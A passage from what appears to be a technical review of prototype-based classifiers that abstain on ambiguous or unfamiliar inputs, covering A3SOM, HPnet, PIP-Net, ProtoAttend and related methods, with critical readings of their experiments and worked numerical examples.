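Cross-entropy measures classification errors on the labelled examples. Distortion measures how well the map fits all the examples, including the unlabelled ones. For each example, it sums the squared distances to all the prototypes, weighted by h, the closeness of each unit to the winning unit on the grid. Suppose a map has three units in a row, with squared distances of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, and the first unit wins. With σ = 1, the weights are 1, 0.61 and 0.14, and the example contributes 0.10 + 0.24 + 0.13 = 0.47. The distortion term therefore favours maps on which the winning unit's neighbours also have prototypes close to the example. Increasing γ makes the map fit the data more closely but leaves it less free to separate the labelled classes.

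The cross-entropy term, as Creux and colleagues print it, rewards a high output for the correct class but has no part that lowers the others. A softmax would lower them anyway, because its outputs sum to one, but separate sigmoids would not, and both rules depend on low outputs for classes that don't fit. The outputs did separate in the experiments, so the software presumably did more than the printed formula specifies.

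Creux and colleagues call the novelty rule the distance rule, although it applies its threshold to an output, not a distance. A3SOM can therefore accept inputs far from all the prototypes, where the distances grow without limit and the ReLU layers can turn them into an output close to 1. In its predecessor, IRSOM, the similarities for such inputs all approach zero, so the outputs settle at fixed values. A3SOM thus lacks a safeguard that IRSOM had, at least against extreme inputs.

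The map did not make A3SOM less accurate than other classifiers. Creux and colleagues compared A3SOM without abstention to eight other methods on six datasets, varying the share of labelled examples. Averaged over these shares, A3SOM had the highest accuracy on every dataset, though often by a small margin. On handwritten digits it reached 97.3%, against 96.9% for the next best method.

### The six-class test

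To test abstention, Creux and colleagues generated 3,000 points in a plane, divided equally among six classes. Three classes overlap heavily, and one lies well apart from the rest.

In the first experiment, the model used only the novelty rule to refuse points. With one global threshold for all classes, it had to refuse just over 60% of the points to catch 90% of its errors. With a separate local threshold for each class, it had to refuse about 20%. If a model made 40 errors on 1,000 points, either method would catch 36 of them, but local thresholds would also discard about 164 correct answers, and a global threshold would discard more than 560.

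Local thresholds help because the same output score can indicate different reliability for different classes. If correct answers for one class typically score 0.7 and wrong answers for another score 0.8, a global threshold high enough to reject the errors also rejects most of the correct answers for the first class.

The gap is probably exaggerated, however. A global threshold is the special case in which all the local ones are equal, so the best combination of local thresholds can never do worse than a global one on the data used to find it. The 20% figure comes from the best of many combinations that Creux and colleagues tried. They did not test the six chosen thresholds on separate points, which would have shown how much of the advantage carries over to new data. The errors in this test were also confusions between known classes, so the result concerns selective risk and not the refusal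 of new classes.

The hidden-label test removed the labels from the class that lies apart from the others, which is the easiest of the six to recognise as new. A3SOM refused this class's points under the novelty rule, and they formed a single group in one corner of the map. It also refused points where the known classes overlap, sometimes under the novelty rule when it should have used the ambiguity rule. These points were scattered across the middle of the map. The position of the refused points therefore separated new from ambiguous cases better than the rules did.

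In this test, Creux and colleagues set each class's novelty threshold to the mean output over all the inputs that the model assigned to that class, and its ambiguity threshold to the mean gap over the same inputs. A mean works well as a threshold if most outputs are high and a few are very low. If nine inputs score 0.98 and one scores 0.28, the mean is 0.91 and the model refuses only the low-scoring one. But if ten inputs score 0.90, 0.91 and so on up to 0.99, the mean is 0.945 and the model refuses half of them, although none is unusual. Unless all the outputs are identical, some lie below their mean, so this method refuses inputs even when none is foreign.

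### The breast cancer study

Creux and colleagues then repeated the hidden-label test on real patient data. Breast cancer has four main molecular subtypes: Luminal A, Luminal B, Her2-enriched and Basal-like. Basal-like tumours have the worst prognosis and don't respond to the treatments for the others, so assigning a patient with a Basal-like tumour to another subtype could be dangerous.

The data came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection with measurements of 19,947 genes for 1,215 patients. The researchers kept only genes from a standard 50-gene signature for classifying breast tumours. They dropped a rare fifth subtype and removed some patients with common subtypes to balance the classes. They removed the labels of all Basal-like patients and 40% of labels at random, and trained A3SOM to recognise the other three subtypes.

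Under the novelty rule, the trained model rejected a connected group of units in one corner of the map. The patients mapped to these units had the Basal-like subtype by their true labels. Without abstention, the model would have assigned them to one of the three known subtypes.

The map also gives a doctor some idea of why the model refused. The prototypes in the corner have low values for the genes of the oestrogen receptor, the progesterone receptor and HER2. Doctors sometimes call Basal-like tumours "triple-negative" because they have little of all three. The Her2-enriched prototypes also have low values for the two hormone receptors, but the highest HER2 values on the map. The map indicates how the refused patients resemble one another, which a low confidence score for each patient would not.

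This is an advantage for finding new classes, and the training labels did not indicate that these patients belonged together. But the distortion term had moved prototypes towards the unlabelled patients during training, so the hidden subtype already had its own region of the map before the test began. If the Basal-like patients had been absent from training, no unit would have represented them. Each new patient would have been assigned to the nearest unit, possibly in the middle of a known subtype, and the refused group might not have appeared on the map.

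The choice of genes also made the task easier, because the 50-gene signature is meant to distinguish the subtypes, including the Basal-like one. Researchers looking for an unknown subtype could not select genes this way, and the genes that distinguish it might not be among the 50. A coloured map also does not show the coverage or the share of Basal-like patients rejected, and with average thresholds the model may have rejected many patients with known subtypes.

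The study also leaves open whether the architecture improved abstention. A3SOM applies its thresholds after training, and they form a separate module in the code published by the Évry laboratory IBISC as *A3SOM*. Creux and colleagues did not compare A3SOM with any other abstaining classifier, on the grounds that other methods could also add abstention after prediction. That is why a comparison would have been informative. An ordinary network with the same thresholds might have abstained on the same patients, and a separate clustering program could then have grouped them. Creux and colleagues suggest including abstention in training as future work, so that the network could learn when to abstain.

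### Prototypes at every level of a class tree

*Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes* (Hase, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduces HPnet, a network that can assign an image to a broad class even when its specific class is new. HPnet uses a tree of classes in which, for example, "vehicle" branches into "ambulance", "pickup" and "sports car". It may therefore be able to recognise a forklift as a vehicle even if it was not trained on forklifts.

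HPnet extends ProtoPNet, an image classifier that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. The first layers turn the photograph into a grid of patches, each described by 32 numbers. Every prototype is identical to a patch from a training photograph, so a person can look at it. For each prototype, the network finds the closest patch in the new photograph and calculates their similarity as log(1 + 1/(d² + ε)), where d is the distance between them and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score for each class is a weighted sum of these similarities.

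ProtoPNet has one set of prototypes, while HPnet has a separate set for every branching point of the tree. At the top, a prototype of a wheel helps distinguish vehicles from animals and weapons. Among vehicles, wheels don't help, so a prototype of red markings on white identifies ambulances. A softmax at each branching point turns the scores into probabilities, which the network multiplies along the path. If a photograph has a 95% probability of showing a vehicle and an 80% probability of showing an ambulance given that it shows a vehicle, the probability of an ambulance is 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%.

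This softmax always divides the full 95% among the known vehicles, so recognising a new one requires an additional model. Hase and colleagues trained a novelty detector for each group, which uses the network's logits to estimate the probability that an image belongs to none of the group's known classes. If the vehicle detector estimates an 80% probability that a forklift belongs to no known vehicle class, "unknown vehicle" gets 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%, and the known vehicles share the remaining 19%.

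Hase and colleagues trained the network on 15 ImageNet classes, with about 1,300 images per class. The loss function combined the classification error with terms that drew each image's patches towards prototypes of its own class and away from those of other classes. Another term discouraged the network from using other classes' prototypes as evidence. Every five rounds of training, the algorithm replaced each prototype with the nearest patch from its class. The researchers also trained the network to give all classes equal probabilities on images of random noise.

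Hase and colleagues held out 15 other ImageNet classes, including taxi cabs, forklifts, tractors and revolvers. Image classifiers usually start from a network already trained on all of ImageNet, which includes the held-out classes. To keep those classes unseen, they trained VGG-16, a standard image network, from random weights on the 15 known classes and used its layers as the starting point for their model.

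| Network | Exact class, known images | Group, known images | Group, held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 82.2% | 92.8% | 62.3% |
| HPnet | 82.6% | 93.6% | 62.2% |

The figures are averages over five trained networks. Guessing would place about 17% of the held-out images in the correct group, so both networks recognised many familiar features in them. But VGG-16, which has no tree, did as well as HPnet by adding up the probabilities of the known classes in each group. A version of HPnet without the tree scored about 60%. The tree's contribution is a separate explanation at each level.

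HPnet classified only 53% of the revolvers as weapons, and gave one a 99% probability of being an everyday object. Inspecting the prototypes behind that mistake can help a user diagnose it, but HPnet cannot abstain at the level of groups, so it would send such a revolver to the detector for everyday objects.

Hase and colleagues tested the detectors on equal numbers of known and held-out images, so guessing would be right half the time. The two detectors that used all the logits, a logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, were right about 74% of the time. A threshold on the largest probability was right 52% of the time. If the two steps fail independently, and the detectors do as well on held-out images as on known ones, about 0.62 × 0.74 = 46% of held-out images would be labeled correctly, for example as "unknown vehicle".

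The detectors were also trained on other held-out classes, which a deployed system might lack. The vehicle detector, for instance, learned from taxi cabs, forklifts and tractors before it was tested on mountain bikes, so its training data showed what logits unknown vehicles tend to produce. A3SOM learned from unlabelled examples of the class it was supposed to refuse. Neither experiment measures how well a network refuses a new class when it has learned only from known ones.

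Hase and colleagues did not train the same detectors on VGG-16's logits, so we can't tell from their results whether prototypes make novelty easier to detect. The 74% result also isn't abstention by construction, because it comes from a separate classifier that an engineer could add to any network.

### Typing virus sequences

Kaden, Bohnsack and colleagues (2021) used a reject option that relies only on known classes in *Learning vector quantization as an interpretable classifier for the detection of SARS-CoV-2*. They classified genetic sequences of the coronavirus into three types, A, B and C, which other researchers had identified from the virus's family tree. They represented each sequence by the frequencies of the 64 possible three-letter combinations of the genetic letters A, C, G and T. The classifier has one prototype for each type and measures distances after a learned linear transformation,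 which also shows the combinations that matter most.

The model rejects a sequence if it lies too far from its nearest prototype. Each prototype's limit is the 95th percentile of its distances to the training sequences assigned to it. This is novelty rejection, and the model has no rule for rejecting ambiguous sequences.

The final model refused seven of the 156 training sequences and classified the rest without error. With a 95th-percentile limit, the model refuses about 5% of the training data whatever they look like, so the seven refusals are not evidence that those sequences were unusual. In cross-validation, where the test sequences were not used for training, the accuracy without refusals was 97.4%.

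Kaden and colleagues also applied the model to a second database of 892 sequences of undetermined type, and it rejected 495 of them. The reported counts of accepted and rejected sequences add up to 962, not 892, but the model rejected more than half on either total. It would have rejected about 5% if the new sequences had resembled the old ones. The limit therefore detected a change in the data without needing examples of new types.

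The cause of the change is less certain. The training sequences dated from before March 4, 2020, while the second database ran into April. Many of the refused sequences came from March, and Kaden and colleagues suspect an accumulation of mutations. Differences between the databases or sequencing errors could also have contributed, and nobody could check individual refusals because the sequences' true types were unknown. The refused sequences were scattered around the known types instead of forming a separate group, as the Basal-like patients did on A3SOM's map. This suggests that the known types had drifted rather than that a distinct new type had appeared.

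### Tracing synthetic speech to its generator

Investigators who find a fake speech recording may want to know which program produced it. New speech generators appear constantly, so a useful classifier must decline to attribute recordings from programs missing from its training data. Negroni, Bestagini and Tubaro (2026), in *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks*, adapted ProtoPNet to this task. Their network converts four seconds of sound into a spectrogram, an image of the strength of each frequency over time, and compares parts of it with parts of training spectrograms.

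The network was trained on English recordings from 44 families of generators and tested on 11 families added to the dataset only in its latest update. This closely imitates deployment, because the hidden classes actually appeared later. The training data contained no recordings from these families, labeled or unlabeled.

The network scores each known family by the recording's highest similarity to any of that family's prototypes. It accepts the recording if the best family's score exceeds the second-best by a large enough margin. In preliminary experiments, this margin worked much better than the highest similarity alone. The margin measures ambiguity, but the network uses it to detect novelty. Negroni and colleagues explain that an unknown recording tends to match several known families weakly and none strongly.

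They compared networks with three and six prototypes per family. The baseline was ResNet18, the same image network without prototypes.

| Measure | ResNet18 | 3 prototypes | 6 prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on known families | 99.06% | 99.27% | 99.65% |
| AUROC, known against unseen | not tested | 0.898 | 0.838 |
| FPR95 | not tested | 29.6% | 32.4% |
| Unseen recordings refused | not tested | 68.8% | 67.2% |

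The last row uses a threshold chosen in advance on recordings from known families. More prototypes improved accuracy on known families but made the network worse at refusing unseen ones. Negroni and colleagues suggest that additional prototypes cover more of the feature space, so an unseen generator is more likely to fall near one. The AUROC fell clearly, but the other two measures changed by less than three percentage points, and a comparison of two settings is weak evidence for a general rule. The comparison does show that accuracy on known classes is a poor guide to choosing a network that has to abstain. ResNet18 was not tested on unseen families, so the study can't show whether prototypes improved refusal.

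Refusal rates varied widely between generators. The network with three prototypes refused 94.2% of the recordings from MiniCPM-o-2.6 but only 2.4% of those from Veena. It attributed 99.7% of the Veena recordings to one known generator, Orpheus. Veena and Orpheus build on the same language model, a three-billion-parameter version of Llama, so their recordings probably do resemble each other. Without Veena, the average refusal rate would rise from 68.8% to 75.5%.

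The Veena recordings count as errors because the dataset lists Veena and Orpheus as different families. Attributing them to Orpheus would mislead an investigator who needs the exact program, but would correctly inform one who wants to know the underlying technology. The margin could not have flagged the problem, because recordings from a new class that closely resembles one known class produce the same clear lead as genuine members of that known class.

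## Tests on unrelated images of networks that add up prototype evidence

Some prototype networks add up the evidence for each class separately, so they can abstain when every total is low. The margin between the two best classes does not show that the evidence for both is weak. The networks' designers have tested this kind of abstention mainly on images that have little in common with the training data, such as photographs of cars shown to a pet classifier.

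### ProtoPNet

PIP-Net, the best-known network of this kind, descends from ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen and colleagues published in 2019. ProtoPNet and another of its descendants, HPnet, score each class by how closely parts of a new photograph match prototypes, which are patches from training images. ProtoPNet's users choose the number of prototypes in advance, usually ten per class, so a classifier of 200 bird species has 2,000.

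Ten prototypes can be more than a class needs. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) found that five of the ten prototypes for the western grebe, a water bird, showed its neck. PIP-Net lets classes share prototypes and discards those that no class needs. Its bird classifier used about 495 prototypes and identified 84.3% of test images correctly, compared with 79.2% for ProtoPNet.

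### How PIP-Net scores an image

PIP-Net begins with the layers of an ordinary image network. With a network called ConvNeXt, these layers turn a photograph into a grid of 26 × 26 patches, each described by 768 numbers. Each of the 768 positions in this list stands for one possible prototype. A prototype is therefore a learned detector and not a stored patch. To see what it detects, a user looks at the training patches that activate it most. The network then computes the class scores in three steps:

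1. In each patch, a softmax turns the 768 numbers into shares that add up to 1. A share of 0.9 means that the patch very probably shows that prototype.
2. For each prototype, the network keeps the highest share found anywhere in the image. This step is called max-pooling, and the result is the prototype's presence score.
3. Each class multiplies the presence scores by its own weights and adds up the products. No weight is negative, and more than 99% of them are zero.

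The table shows an invented classifier with two dog breeds and five prototypes. The last three columns give the presence scores for three photographs and the resulting class scores.

| Prototype | Weight for beagle | Weight for pug | Beagle on a lawn | Car in a street | Bird on a lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drooping brown ear | 3 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| White muzzle | 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
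| Flat black face | 0 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Smooth shiny surface | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Score for beagle | | | 4.30 | 0.35 | 2.00 |
| Score for pug | | | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Suppose the classifier accepts an image as a beagle if its beagle score is at least 1.8. It rejects the car, whose strongest match is a prototype that counts towards neither breed. But it accepts the bird as a beagle, because the bird's white throat resembles a white muzzle. The sheet at least makes this error easy to trace. In the real pet classifier, a typical prediction involves about four prototypes that have weight for at least one class, including two that have weight for the predicted breed.

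### How PIP-Net learns its prototypes

Training has two stages. During the first, which lasts ten passes through the data, the network learns prototypes without using the class labels. It receives two altered versions of each image, for instance with different colours, and has to assign corresponding patches to the same prototype. The alignment loss for a pair of patches is

−log(z′ · z″),

where z′ and z″ are their lists of shares, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If both patches give one prototype a share of 1, the loss is 0. If both divide their shares equally between two prototypes, the product is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69, even though the lists are identical. The loss thus rewards patches for matching and also for belonging to a single prototype.

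The network could satisfy this loss by assigning every patch of every image to the same prototype. A second term, the tanh loss, prevents that. For each prototype, it adds up the presence scores over a batch of images and computes

−log(tanh(sum)).

The loss is 3.0 when the sum is 0.05 but only 0.04 when the sum is 2. One or two clear appearances per batch are therefore enough to keep the loss low, so a rare prototype adds hardly more to the loss than a common one such as sky.

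In the second stage, which lasts 60 further passes, the network also learns to classify. The usual classification loss applies a softmax to the class scores. Once one class is well ahead, its softmax probability is close to 1, and training does little to remove unnecessary weights from the other classes. Normalising the scores first would help, but it can make a low score meaningless. Batch normalisation, a standard method, turns zeros into other numbers. Dividing the scores by their Euclidean length keeps zeros at zero but enlarges weak evidence, so scores of 0.02 and 0.01 would become 0.89 and 0.45.

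Nauta and colleagues instead apply the softmax to

o = log((pw)² + 1),

where pw is the weighted sum of the presence scores for a class. A sum of 0 gives an output of 0, a sum of 5 gives 3.3 and a sum of 10 gives 4.6. Because doubling a large sum adds so little, training gains more from lowering the weights of irrelevant prototypes than from raising weights that are already large. After training, the network drops both the logarithm and the softmax over classes and uses the plain sum.

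These losses make low scores possible but don't train the network to produce them for unrelated images. All the training images show known classes, and no loss term lowers the scores of other images.

### Why some prototype is always present

PIP-Net has no softmax over classes at test time, but it keeps the one over prototypes. This limits its abstention. The shares in any patch add up to 1, and each presence score is at least as large as the prototype's share in that patch. The presence scores of an image therefore add up to at least 1:

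p₁ + p₂ + … + p₇₆₈ ≥ 1.

The prototype scores can never all be zero, even if the image contains no known part, but each can be small if the evidence is spread over many prototypes.

A class score is the sum of the presence scores, each multiplied by the class's weight for that prototype. Dividing it by the sum of the presence scores gives the average weight of the prototypes found, with the more strongly present ones counting for more. That sum is at least 1, so the average cannot exceed the class score. If the class score is 0.1, for example, the average weight is at most 0.1. An image can therefore score near zero for every class only if it weakly matches prototypes of many different classes or, like the car, matches mainly prototypes with little or no class weight.

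Of the 768 prototypes in the ConvNeXt version of the pet classifier, only about 172 have weight for any breed. The other 596 or so can absorb evidence without raising a score. The bird classifier has about 273 prototypes without class weight, and the car classifier has 253. The tanh loss probably helps keep these prototypes in use, since it rewards every prototype for appearing in a batch, whether or not it has class weight. If training had given every prototype a weight of at least 2 for some class, the class scores of any image would add up to at least 2. A classifier with two breeds would then have to give one of them a score of at least 1, but one with 37 breeds, like the pet classifier, could still divide the total into scores of about 0.05 each.

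Spare prototypes don't guarantee a refusal. The softmax over prototypes, like one over classes, depends only on the differences between its inputs, which here are a patch's 768 numbers. It therefore divides a full share among the prototypes even for a patch of car tyre that matches none of them well, and the closest match may be a weighted prototype. Max-pooling increases the risk, because one patch is enough to make a prototype count as present. If each of the 676 patches independently had a 0.1% chance of strongly matching a weighted prototype by accident, at least one would do so in 49% of foreign images. Neighbouring patches are not independent, and a single match may not reach the threshold, but larger grids allow more accidental matches.

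ProtoPNet's similarities have no such lower limit. Each depends only on the distance between one prototype and the image patch closest to it, so an unrelated image whose features lie far from all the prototypes has low similarity to every one of them.

### Pets, birds and cars

Besides the pet classifier, Nauta and colleagues trained one PIP-Net on 200 species of bird and another on 196 models of car. They tested all three in the same way, with thresholds that accept 95% of known images.

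| Known collection | Pets accepted | Birds accepted | Cars accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | – | 12.9% | 0.9% |
| Birds | 8.1% | – | 1.1% |
| Cars | 5.6% | 7.8% | – |

PIP-Net rejected at least 87% of unrelated images in every pairing without training on any of them. The pet and bird classifiers almost never accepted cars, but the car classifier accepted 5.6% of pets and 7.8% of birds. Backgrounds may explain part of this difference, since photographs of cars can include trees and grass, while few photographs of birds include any part of a car. The number of spare prototypes doesn't explain the results, because the pet classifier had the most and still had the highest rate of false acceptance.

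Each class had its own threshold. The scores are plain sums, so a breed with four heavily weighted prototypes can score much higher than one with two, and a single threshold would not suit both. An ordinary classifier could also use separate thresholds, but the published results don't include an ordinary classifier. They therefore show that PIP-Net abstained on most of these images, but not that it abstained on more of them than a ConvNeXt with a threshold on its maximum softmax probability would have. Nauta and colleagues take the results as confirmation that sparse weights help to detect foreign images, but the results include no version of PIP-Net with dense weights for comparison.

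The unrelated images may not have been entirely new to PIP-Net either, because it started from pretrained layers. ImageNet, the usual dataset for pretraining, contains many images of dogs, birds and cars.

All six pairings also involve very different kinds of object. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues used ProtoPNet to measure how much that helps detection. They trained it on 150 of the 200 bird species and scored each test image by the distance to its nearest prototype. The AUROC was 0.958 for photographs of house numbers but only 0.691 for the 50 species left out of training. So if one image of a known species is paired with one of an unseen species, the unseen species lies closer to a prototype in about three of every ten pairs. PIP-Net might do better or worse on unseen species, but its results for cars are weak evidence either way.

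Nauta and colleagues also show that PIP-Net can give two classes high scores at once when a photograph contains two animals. That would be useful for ambiguity rejection, but they only give examples and don't measure how often it works or report selective risk. The design can also reduce accuracy, which would give an ordinary classifier with a threshold an initial advantage. On 158 classes of everyday objects and animals, PIP-Net was right 85% of the time and an ordinary ConvNeXt 91%.

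### Agreement among training examples

*ProtoAttend* (Arık and Pfister, 2019) uses whole training examples as prototypes and chooses different ones for each input. The network compares the input with a large sample of training examples and gives each an attention weight, so that the weights add up to 1. It then takes the weighted average of the examples' internal representations and computes the class from the result.

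The network's confidence is the total weight of the training examples whose label matches the predicted class. Suppose it predicts "beagle" for a photograph using two beagles with weights of 0.4 and 0.3, a basset hound with 0.2 and a pug with 0.1. The confidence is 0.7, so with a threshold of 0.8 the network would abstain, and the user could see which breeds caused the disagreement.

ProtoAttend needs special training for this score to be useful. Its loss trains the network to classify each input correctly from the input's own representation, from the combined representation of the examples, and from an equal mixture of both. Arık and Pfister tested the effect on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. When they trained only on the input's own representation, as in an ordinary classifier, accuracy was 94.3%, but it fell to 13.1% when the network had to rely on the examples. Average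 confidence was 0.03 for correct answers and 0.19 for wrong ones, so a threshold would tend to reject correct answers more often than wrong ones. With the combined loss, the examples alone gave 94.5% accuracy, and average confidence was 0.93 for correct answers and 0.05 for wrong ones.

This is clear evidence that training, and not just a comparison with examples, can create a useful score for abstention. It doesn't establish that the score is better than a softmax probability. Arık and Pfister compared the accuracy of ProtoAttend at different levels of coverage with three other methods:

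- On handwritten digits, its accuracy rose faster, as it refused more cases, than that of deep k-nearest neighbours, which checks whether similar training examples agree at several layers of a network.
- On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, it also improved faster than the trust score, which compares a classifier's answer with that of a nearest-neighbour method.
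- An ensemble of four networks was more accurate on CIFAR-10 from the start, and improved about as fast as ProtoAttend did.

Refusing a few cases helped considerably where the network was already accurate. On DBPedia, a collection of encyclopaedia texts, ProtoAttend classified about 98.2% of cases correctly when it answered all of them. Refusing 3% of cases roughly halved its error rate, to 0.91%.

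Unrelated images are harder for ProtoAttend, because its attention weights must add up to 1 and every training example has a class label. PIP-Net can assign evidence to prototypes that no class uses, but ProtoAttend must assign all its attention to labelled examples. It can therefore recognise an unrelated image only if the examples it chooses have different labels. If all the attention for a photograph of a fox went to beagles, the confidence would be 1.

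The AUROC was 0.838 with CIFAR-10 as the known collection and photographs of house numbers as the foreign images. Arık and Pfister describe this as on par with the best methods of the time. An AUROC of 0.838 means that a randomly chosen house number still scored higher than a randomly chosen animal or vehicle in about one pair in six.

The version that was best for abstention was also the hardest to interpret. On CIFAR-10, 90% of the attention weight in a typical decision was spread over 1,453 training examples. A sparser version reduced this to 14, and a version with an extra penalty reduced it to three, with a loss of less than half a percentage point in accuracy. But fewer examples leave fewer possible levels of disagreement, and Arık and Pfister recommend the dense version for deciding when to abstain. The design therefore does not easily provide both a short list of examples and a finely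 graded confidence score. It also took about 4.5 times as long to train on CIFAR-10 as an ordinary network.

### A student network that can match nothing

Chong, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Scalable and Unified Example-based Explanation and Outlier Detection*, removed the requirement that similarities add up to 1. They trained an ordinary network (the teacher), then a prototype network (the student) that learned from both the true labels and the teacher's probabilities. The student's prototypes are whole training images. After each pass through the data, the algorithm replaces the least useful 30% of them with other training images. The set stays fixed once training ends.

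The student computes a separate similarity between 0 and 1 for each prototype and adds these up with learned weights to classify the image. It also sorts them and computes an outlier score:

outlier score = 1 − average of the highest similarities.

The score is 1 minus the average of the 20 highest similarities. An average of 0.85 gives a score of 0.15, while an average of 0.30 gives 0.70, and the network can then flag the image for a person to check. The prototypes may belong to any class. Chong and colleagues also tried counting only prototypes of the predicted class, as ProtoAttend does, but this worked less well.

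The student has several versions. One averages the features over the whole image before comparing the result with a prototype. Another matches each part of the new image to the most similar part of the prototype, wherever that part is. A third group adds learned attention to the important places.

The known images were ten kinds of indoor and outdoor scene, patches of lymph node tissue with or without tumours, and 50 models of car. The outliers were photographs of flowers and copies of the test images altered with random strokes or unnatural colours. The table gives the AUROC for two students, using the 20 highest similarities, and for two baselines: the teacher's maximum softmax probability and an isolation forest, a standard outlier detector that separates unusual cases by repeated random splits.

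| Known images and outliers | Teacher, softmax | Isolation forest | Student, averaged features | Student, best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, flowers | 0.934 | 0.678 | 0.993 | 0.984 |
| Scenes, strokes | 0.677 | 0.687 | 0.692 | 0.765 |
| Scenes, colours | 0.690 | 0.482 | 0.852 | 0.790 |
| Tissue, strokes | 0.527 | 0.723 | 0.574 | 0.661 |
| Tissue, colours | 0.326 | 0.580 | 0.358 | 0.394 |
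| Cars, strokes | 0.760 | 0.874 | 0.808 | 0.799 |
| Cars, colours | 0.789 | 0.854 | 0.859 | 0.782 |

The student with averaged features outperformed the teacher's softmax in all seven tests, by between 0.02 and 0.16. It was also more accurate on known images, classifying 82.9% of scenes correctly against the teacher's 80.1%. Unlike the PIP-Net results, these include a post-hoc baseline, and they favour the prototypes. However, the isolation forest did better than both students in three of the seven tests.

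Only the flower images were unrelated to the known classes. The other tests measure how well a network detects damaged or unusual pictures of known classes, such as a kitchen with a line drawn across it. On the flowers, the student scored 0.993, a clear improvement on the teacher's 0.934, but Generalized ODIN, which adds a different confidence calculation to an ordinary network, reached 0.995 without prototypes. ProtoPNet with a threshold on its softmax probability scored 0.847 in the same experiment, so a self-explainable network can do worse than an ordinary one if its designers threshold the wrong quantity.

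The number of similarities in the average also had a large effect. For tissue with altered colours, the best-match student had an AUROC of 0.394 with the top 20 prototypes, so altered images usually scored as more familiar than real ones. Averaging over all 40 raised the AUROC to 0.823. For cars with altered colours, the same change lowered it from 0.782 to 0.265. A user who doesn't know what the outliers will look like has no obvious way to choose between these settings.

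Better explanations did not make the students better at refusing. Chong and colleagues judged the students' heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that support the answer, by erasing the marked parts and checking how quickly the class score fell. A student with attention produced the best heatmaps on scenes, but its AUROC on flowers was 0.906, below the teacher's.

The comparison with the teacher changes both the network and the score. The tables don't include baselines that use the students' own softmax probabilities or the nearest training examples in the teacher's feature space. The second baseline would matter most, because Sharma and Mourya found that nearest neighbours worked better than their prototype ratio in the same features. If this baseline matched the student, the advantage would come from measuring similarity, not from building prototypes into the classifier.

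### Medical images

Later studies have applied PIP-Net to medicine, where difficult cases could go to a doctor when the network abstains, but have mainly examined its classifications and prototypes. In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) added artefacts to images and switched off prototypes to see how the predictions changed. This tests whether a person can correct the network but doesn't test whether it abstains on unfamiliar scans.

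*Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) found that in one run on mammograms, only 16 of PIP-Net's 48 prototypes corresponded to abnormalities that experts had marked. The other 32 could add evidence from tissue irrelevant to the diagnosis, which would make an unrelated image less likely to get a low total.

In *A Simple Improvement to PIP-Net for Medical Image Anomaly Detection*, Kobayashi and Yamaguchi (2024) changed the scoring so that only evidence of an abnormality counts. This improved detection on X-rays of bones and joints and required fewer prototypes. But if a near-zero score means "normal", the network would presumably classify an unrelated image as healthy, whereas the original PIP-Net might have refused to classify it.

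*Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) surveys prototype networks in medical imaging up to November 2026 and examines 101 studies in detail. Only four describe a network that detects or rejects unknown inputs, and only one of those networks explains its answers through parts of the image. The survey includes the medical study of PIP-Net, but it is not one of the four. Le and colleagues consider it an open question whether prototype networks can abstain on unfamiliar images while keeping their explanations sound. They recommend testing the networks under controlled changes of scanner, hospital and disease, using risk–coverage curves and checking whether the explanations remain stable.

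They also point out that in 98 of the 101 studies, a prototype is a single point, so the distance to it does not show how widely the class varies around it. An image at a given distance could be an ordinary member of a varied class or a clear outlier from a uniform one. Prototypes in the form of probability distributions can represent this difference.

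## Tests on unrelated images of networks with probabilistic prototypes

Three networks use probabilistic prototypes, which also store how widely the examples around them vary. This learned spread should make a network better at refusing unrelated images, but it contributes less to the three networks' refusals than one might expect.

### Distance and spread

Suppose a network describes every dog by a single number. Pugs look much alike, and their numbers follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Mongrels vary more, and their numbers have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. The table compares two new photographs. The density is the height of a class's bell curve at the given number.

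| | Photograph at 4 | Photograph at 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest mean | Pug, 4 away | Mongrel, 4 away |
| Distance in standard deviations | 4 | 1 |
| Members of that class at least as far out | 0.006% | 32% |
| Density under "pug" | 0.00013 | almost 0 |
| Density under "mongrel" | 0.00003 | 0.060 |

If each prototype were a single point at the mean, the network would treat the two photographs alike, even though the first would be a very unusual pug and the second is an ordinary mongrel. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) similarly notes that a wide Gaussian can respond strongly to inputs far from its mean, while a very narrow one may respond only to near-exact matches.

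It is also unclear what a single-point prototype represents. In *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That*, Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues (2024) ask whether a blue jay prototype stands for the bird's colour, its shape or the texture of its feathers. Their network, ProtoFlow, learns a centre for each prototype and a separate spread along each feature dimension. It can also turn random samples from a prototype back into images, so a person can see what varies.

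Density helps a network refuse only if the network uses it before comparing the classes. If pugs and mongrels are equally common, the photograph at 4 has an 80% probability of showing a pug, because its density under "pug" is four times its density under "mongrel". This probability depends only on the ratio of the two densities, so, like a softmax output, it doesn't show how low both are. The photograph's total density is about 360 times lower than that of the photograph at 24, so a cut-off on total density can separate the two.

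A single density cut-off still rejects a larger share of varied classes, because a wider bell curve has a lower peak. A minimum density of 0.05 under the correct class would reject 4% of pugs but 24% of mongrels.

### MGProto

Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture of Gaussian-distributed Prototypes with Generative Modelling*, introduced MGProto, a relative of ProtoPNet whose prototypes are Gaussians. A feature extractor turns a photograph into a grid of patches, and each class has its own mixture of Gaussians. The density of a patch's features f under class c is

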